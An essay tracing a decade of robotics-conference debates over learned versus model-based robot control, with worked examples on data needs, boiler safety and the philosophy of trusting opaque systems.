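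In June 2016, participants in a workshop at Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), an annual conference, discussed whether the sceptics about deep learning were right. McCormac (2016) reports in *Overview* that people wondered where the sceptics were. At the end of the day, Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning at Berkeley, asked for a show of hands. Of the 150 to 200 people there, about 5 to 10 called themselves sceptics, and many of those still thought deep learning was a useful tool. One of their worries was that nobody could guarantee what a network would do in a particular situation.

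John Leonard of MIT said he had been very sceptical until five months earlier, when he saw NVIDIA's work on steering a car directly from camera images. He was presumably impressed that a network could steer a car at all, rather than by the car's safety, since it still needed a human to take over about every five minutes.

Dieter Fox of the University of Washington had changed his mind because of programs that track a person's hand. In theory, he said, model-based methods have limits on their errors, but in practice those limits are hard to get and the programs are brittle. One such program fits a 3D model of a hand to the points a camera measures. It pairs each model point with the nearest measured point, shifts the model to bring the pairs closer, and repeats.

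A simplified hand shows how this goes wrong. Suppose five fingertips lie in a row, 2 cm apart, and the hand moves 1.5 cm to the right between two camera frames. Four of the fingertips in the program's model are now 0.5 cm from a neighbouring finger and 1.5 cm from the correct one, so the program pairs them with the neighbour. These four pull the model to the left, while the leftmost fingertip, with no neighbour on that side, pulls it to the right. The pulls soon cancel, and the model settles 1.6 cm from where it should be. An engineer can explain every step, but the answer is still wrong. A network that locates the hand from scratch in each frame doesn't need a good starting guess.

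Nicholas Roy of MIT preferred aircraft engineers' model-based approach to safety. He called deep networks "hyperparameterised function approximators" so often that it became a running joke. Most people there, including the whole panel, thought nobody could test every situation a robot might meet, so somebody would have to set a tolerable failure rate, such as a number of crashes per million miles. Many also argued that roads are too complicated for aircraft methods, and that driverless cars might save a great many lives without them. Regulators still take roughly Roy's approach with airliners, but people now judge Waymo by something close to the failure rate the panel had in mind.

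Organisers and speakers from the workshop later wrote *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018), which discusses how far anyone can trust a network when a wrong classification could be catastrophic. Abbeel had expected that within five years a network might come with a switch that signalled when its surroundings were too unfamiliar. Ten years after that prediction, an alarm developed by Ahmed and colleagues caught 99% of one robot policy's failures, but only in simulation.

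### Does deep learning get in the way of science?

According to Jamieson's *The Pervasiveness of Deep Learning in Robotics Research*, deep learning was the largest category of papers at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) by 2018. In 2019, at ICRA in Montreal, four roboticists debated whether the spread of deep learning was impeding scientific insight. Someone could accept that learned controllers work and still vote for this motion, on the grounds that making robots walk better was not helping researchers understand walking.

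IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2019) lists Oliver Brock and Ryan Gariepy for the motion, and Angela Schoellig and Nicholas Roy against it. Roy was defending deep learning, although he had been the most outspoken defender of models in 2016. He may not have been arguing his own view, since *The future of robotics research*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, reports that some panellists at these debates argued against their own beliefs and still won people over. Brock's side fits what he said in 2016, when he called himself a "proud alchemist" and urged the field to work towards chemistry.

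Jamieson's paper opposed the motion. It argued that engineers could learn about a task by studying a network trained to do it. A driving network given only video had learned to detect the edges of the road, and professional Go players were learning from the program AlphaGo. On safety, Jamieson cited a method that Schoellig had helped develop for learning a policy while guaranteeing stability.

The Go players learned by watching what AlphaGo did, not by looking inside it. ANYmal's engineers learned from watching their robot that it could walk efficiently with straighter knees. But Jamieson also admitted that hardly anyone in robotics was studying what the networks had learned, which supports the other side's case, because the field doesn't gain the insight in a network if nobody looks for it.

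Participants at the same workshop debated whether robots need regulation and certification as strict as aviation's, even if this slows innovation. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine reports that opponents considered robots inherently hard to certify because their behaviour can change over time and often depends on unpredictable people. This makes standards hard to write, but it is a poor reason to let such robots near people without one.

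### Will data solve robotics?

ICRA 2025, held in Atlanta in May, ended with a debate on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of the debate in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. They used "data" to mean large sets of demonstrations for training networks to control robots without a model.

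*Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025) reports that each of the six speakers had three minutes to argue for an assigned side, and moved towards a personal opinion only in the questions and closing remarks. All six turned out to hold views somewhere between the two sides. Their speeches therefore show how strong a case each side had, but are poor evidence of what the speakers believe.

The accounts also disagree about who was on which side. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* has Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake for data, Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park for models, and Animesh Garg recommending a mixture. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* has three on each side, with Garg for data. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate that appears to be Garg's own, calls data indispensable, so the second account is probably right about the speeches. Garg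 may well have recommended a mixture later in the session. (Kaelbling spoke in the debate but is not among the authors of the published version.)

Rus argued that physics-based models work well in controlled places but fail once a robot has to fold laundry or work beside a person. Her laboratory records people cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, so that robots can learn from rare mishaps nobody would think to program. She also warned that the kinds of networks that work for language may be wrong for robots.

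Tedrake, whose team had trained a robot to core and slice apples, said that as the number of demonstrations grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes, though no one had programmed it to. He suggested that roboticists might have to discard models they had spent years building, and said that after seeing enough successful demonstrations, "you start believing in data". But he hoped that studying the trained networks would eventually lead to simple models that explain them.

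Garg said that robotics had split into many communities, each with its own methods, and that learning from data could give them a common foundation. He thought that roboticists who insisted on having a model first would end up in "analysis paralysis" on complicated tasks.

On the other side, Kaelbling said, "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." She also asked how much a robot should know in advance and how much it should learn. Billard compared the robot to a student, who needs well-chosen examples more than a large number of them. She also said the field didn't need more papers, after Rus suggested that her opponents read more of them.

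Park objected to the energy and tedious human labour that large models require, and to the small share of cases they get wrong, since in a driverless car those may be the fatal ones. He wanted engineers to build in what they already know about motion and force. For example, if somebody turns a mug on a table by 30 degrees, the right grasp should turn by 30 degrees too. In symbols,

*π*(*Ro*) = *Rπ*(*o*)

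where *o* is the mug's position and orientation, *π* is the policy and *R* is the rotation. With this rule built in, the network needs to see the mug at only one angle. Without it, an engineer who wants an example every 10 degrees needs 36 times as many.

But the robot's arm is fixed to one side of the table, so some of the rotated grasps will be out of reach, and a network that has to obey the rule can't learn a different grasp for those angles. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI* makes this objection in general terms, warning that an incomplete model can hide the best solution. Park is right that a correct model saves data, but an engineer needs some data to find out whether the model is correct, and Garg is right that a wrong one can make the task impossible.

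When an audience member asked about safety, Goldberg, the moderator, described a demonstration in which a robot using only model-based control shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor. Goldberg jokingly proposed a data-driven version for the following year.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025) set out his own position that August in an editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then contained about one year's worth. It had taken just under a year to collect, so at that rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

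The other sources of training data have problems too. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but a program can't reliably work out exactly how a hand moves in three dimensions from a flat picture. Simulation works well for walking and flying but badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. If robots recorded one year of data this year and the amount doubled every year, the total after *n* years would be

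1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

which passes 100,000 in the seventeenth year. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, either. In July 2026 Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, put the requirement at about 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years (董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*). That would be for a robot that does common tasks with a basic success rate of 70 to 80%. Yao also runs a data company.

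Goldberg agrees that learning without models will eventually win. For the next few years, he advises combining it with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning modules that engineers can test, repair and replace one at a time. Robots built this way can start useful work now and collect data while working. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, which is tolerable in a parcel depot.

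Goldberg's argument is about getting robots to work soon, and it doesn't depend on anyone's right to an explanation. If the data gap closed, he would lose his main reason for keeping the models, though a safety engineer might still have reasons to keep them.

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* describes its author's shift from favouring planning and separate modules to expecting that data will eventually solve robotics. The essay attributes much of this change to cheaper equipment, which has made data less expensive to collect. A kit with four arms for recording demonstrations costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost.

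### Learned models against learned models

Goldberg returned to the subject at ICRA in Vienna in June 2026. In the talk, which 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* translates into Chinese, he pointed out that Tesla had collected about 50 times as many miles of driving data as Waymo, yet Waymo often did better on measures such as how rarely a person has to take over. He conceded that Waymo's laser scanners might explain the difference. He also found that most of the 160,000 robot tasks in a well-known collection consisted of picking up one object and putting it on another.

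His new proposal was to have a language model write the robot's program instead of controlling the robot directly. Engineers could then read and test the program before the robot moved, even if they couldn't explain the network that wrote it. This would weaken the argument that nobody can write the controller, because a machine might write one that people can read. It would help less with handling a crumpled towel, because neither people nor machines have yet found a short program that does it.

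A month later, at RSS in Sydney, five researchers debated world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next, such as how a cup will move if the robot pushes it. They do part of the job of the physical equations in MPC, but they learn from data. 张 (2026), in *顶会具身辩论赛实况*, reports that the audience voted on three questions.

One debate was about whether to merge the world model and the policy into a single network. Sherry Yang, of Google and New York University, argued against it because the two need different training examples. A world model has to see robots slip and collide to learn physics, but a policy trained on those failures may copy them. Danfei Xu, of Georgia Tech and NVIDIA, added that with separate networks, engineers can tell whether the robot made a wrong prediction or predicted correctly but chose a bad action. The audience narrowly preferred separate networks.

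Some researchers who had given up on writing the equations by hand still wanted to know which part was at fault when a robot failed. They gave this as their reason for dividing one learned system into two, and control engineers give the same reason for dividing a controller into parts.

Yang had also changed her mind, in a way Park would welcome. She used to think that a large enough network trained to generate realistic video would learn the physics it needed. In her experiments, even very large networks remained unreliable when a robot had to make delicate contact with an object, so she now wants to build in more knowledge of physics.

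### What a show of hands can show

| Debate | Question | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| RSS 2016 | Are the sceptics about deep learning right? | 5 to 10 sceptics among 150 to 200 people |
| ICRA 2019 | Is its spread impeding scientific insight? | Polls before and after |
| ICRA 2025 | Will data solve robotics and automation? | Mostly "false", as one attendee remembers it |
| RSS 2026 | Should world models learn mainly from internet and human video, or from robot data? | 61% for video, 39% for robot data |

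The four audiences in this table answered four different questions, so the table is not good evidence of a trend. Somebody who believed all along that robots need both learning and models could have voted against the sceptics in 2016 and against the motion in 2025.

The people in the room had also chosen to be there. Suppose a conference has 600 people, of whom 120 are sceptics. If 8 sceptics and 167 others go to a workshop on deep learning, under 5% of the room will be sceptical, compared with 20% of the whole conference. In 2016 people also had to answer the question in front of their colleagues, after a day of talks, and the person asking was a leading enthusiast. Larry Jackel, who worked with NVIDIA on its driving system, suggested that a sceptic was somebody who thought nobody in their right mind would use neural networks. Nobody admitted to being a sceptic by that definition.

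The 61% in Sydney came from a poll of about a hundred researchers. Even if they had been a random sample of the field, the figure for the whole field could have been anywhere from about 51% to 71%. Polls before and after a debate also measure how persuasive the speakers were, and some speakers argued for positions they didn't hold.

None of these audiences represents the engineers who design autopilots and lifts, many of whom never go to a robot-learning workshop. Jamieson's count of conference papers is better evidence of a change than a show of hands, because a paper takes months to write. But the count shows only what researchers were working on, and a researcher can work on deep learning while thinking it unfit for an airliner.

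### Alchemy and steam engines

In *The age of empiricism in Physical AI* (2025), Rus and Tedrake of MIT CSAIL argued that robotics was following an old pattern, in which people learn how to do something before they learn why it works. They gave sailing ships, engines and aeroplanes as examples, and recommended "building the engine rather than quibbling about the lack of laws of thermodynamics".

Machine-learning researchers had already had this debate in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper written with Benjamin Recht, told their main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine. Alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, he said, but researchers were now building systems that affected health care and public debate. He described a team whose error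 rate in training jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% because somebody had changed how a piece of software rounded numbers.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers had nearly always built things before anyone had the theory, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked.

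LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the field's founding work in 1824. But engineers understood a good deal in the meantime. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Experiments in the 1640s and 1650s had already shown how hard the air pushes. At 14.7 pounds per square inch, it pushes on a piston 21 inches across with a force of about 5,100 pounds, so an engineer could work out the most the engine could ever pull.

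Thermodynamics added a limit on efficiency. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*c/*T*h

where *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, this is about 19%. With steam at 180 °C it is 33%, which explains why hotter steam at higher pressure is worth having. Engineers had started using high-pressure steam around 1800 without knowing this.

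It also made boilers much more dangerous. An official American estimate of 1848 counted 233 explosions on steamboats since 1816, with more than 2,500 people killed. Yet the calculation that matters for a bursting boiler has no thermodynamics in it. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

*s* = *pr*/*t*

where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the plate. At 100 pounds per square inch, a boiler with a radius of 20 inches and quarter-inch plates has a stress of 8,000 pounds per square inch. Suppose its riveted seams fail at 25,000. If rust eats away half the plate, the stress rises to 16,000 and the boiler holds. It also holds if the safety valve sticks and the pressure doubles. If both happen, the stress is 32,000 and the boiler bursts.

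Physicists had worked out the main laws of thermodynamics by the early 1850s, but in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. Inspections, pressure tests and agreed standards for building boilers did more to prevent explosions than Carnot's theory.

The steam engine is a good precedent for building a robot before anyone has a theory of deep learning, but a much worse one for putting the robot among people while waiting for that theory. The knowledge that would have saved the passengers was narrow and mostly available, but owners neglected to apply it. For a humanoid, the similar knowledge would be how hard its arm can hit and how it falls, which Brooks already takes into account when he advises people to stand 3 metres away. The comparison also makes robots look simpler than they are, because a boiler has a pressure gauge and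 a safety valve, while nobody has found a single quantity that shows when a network is about to go wrong.

The aeroplane helps LeCun's case even less. Before they flew in 1903, the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel. They calculated lift with a formula,

*L* = *k V*² *A C*

where *V* is the airspeed, *A* the wing's area and *C* a number they measured for each shape. They found that the accepted value of the constant *k* was about 50% too high, and used 0.0033. For their aircraft's 510 square feet of wing, with a speed of 30 mph and a *C* of 0.5 for illustration, this gives 757 pounds, about what the aircraft weighed with its pilot. They had no good theory of why a wing lifts, but they did have a model that told them how much it would lift before anyone got on board.

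LeCun's list also leaves out practices that people were confident in but that didn't work. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who had been bled early with those bled late, and found that the treatment did far less good than his colleagues believed. He counted who recovered and had no theory of the disease.

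### Trust without an explanation

Some philosophers think this kind of counting can be enough. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation they can't follow if the process that produces its results is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program, varying its assumptions to see whether the results hold, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts. They were writing about scientific simulations, but their argument doesn't depend on what the computer is calculating. Unlike Harvey, who defended opacity, they see no benefit in it.

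Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands how lithium works. They trust these drugs because of careful studies of what happens to patients. Theories of how a treatment works have often been wrong, so a doctor who insists on an explanation may choose a worse treatment. London wants strong evidence that a system is accurate at its particular task, and thinks this matters more than explaining how it works.

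In the same year, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued the opposite, that for high-stakes decisions people should stop trying to explain opaque models and use models that are interpretable from the start. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model on nine decisions in ten is wrong about the tenth, and nobody can tell which decisions it gets wrong.

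Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules predicted this about as accurately. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. A defendant can check those facts and point out a mistake.

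That alternative exists because age and previous offences are already meaningful quantities. A robot's camera, by contrast, produces millions of brightness values, and nobody has reduced towel folding to three rules. Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore applies only to some machines. It fits racing drones fairly well, since Krinner and colleagues made a readable controller nearly as fast as a learned one.

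Her warning about unfaithful explanations applies to nearly all of them, including the comments from Wayve's car and the label from Ahmed and colleagues that correctly predicted a robot arm's movements but reversed them when used to control the arm.

London's comparison with drugs also has problems. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after its trial, but a company may retrain its robot, and the earlier trial did not test the new network. Patients in a trial agree to take part, and a doctor can stop their treatment, but a person walking past a robot has not consented, and no one reviews the robot's commands before it moves.

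The theory also doesn't settle which process has to be reliable, a question philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot fails on ten of 10,000 trips, which makes it 99.9% reliable. If four of those failures happened during the 20 trips when it passed a child sitting on the floor, it is 80% reliable on trips past children. The parents of a child in that corridor will want the second figure, but the hospital can give it to them only if somebody recorded where the children were. Waymo's cars raised the same problem when they performed well on average but drove into closed freeway lanes.

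Reliability can still be a good reason to trust a moving machine. A defendant needs reasons to appeal, but a person in a corridor mostly needs the robot not to hit them, and a reliable robot achieves that whether or not anyone can explain it. The evidence of reliability does have to cover the situations in which people could get hurt, and someone has to collect it again when the software changes in a way that could affect their safety.

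Rudin also makes a more modest proposal that anyone who wants to use an opaque model should first report how well an interpretable one does the same task. This would suit robots better than a ban. A company with a towel-folding robot could report that nobody has an interpretable controller that folds towels. A company that sells a learned walking policy for flat factory floors would have to compare it with the model-based controllers that already work there, and might find it hard to justify using the network.
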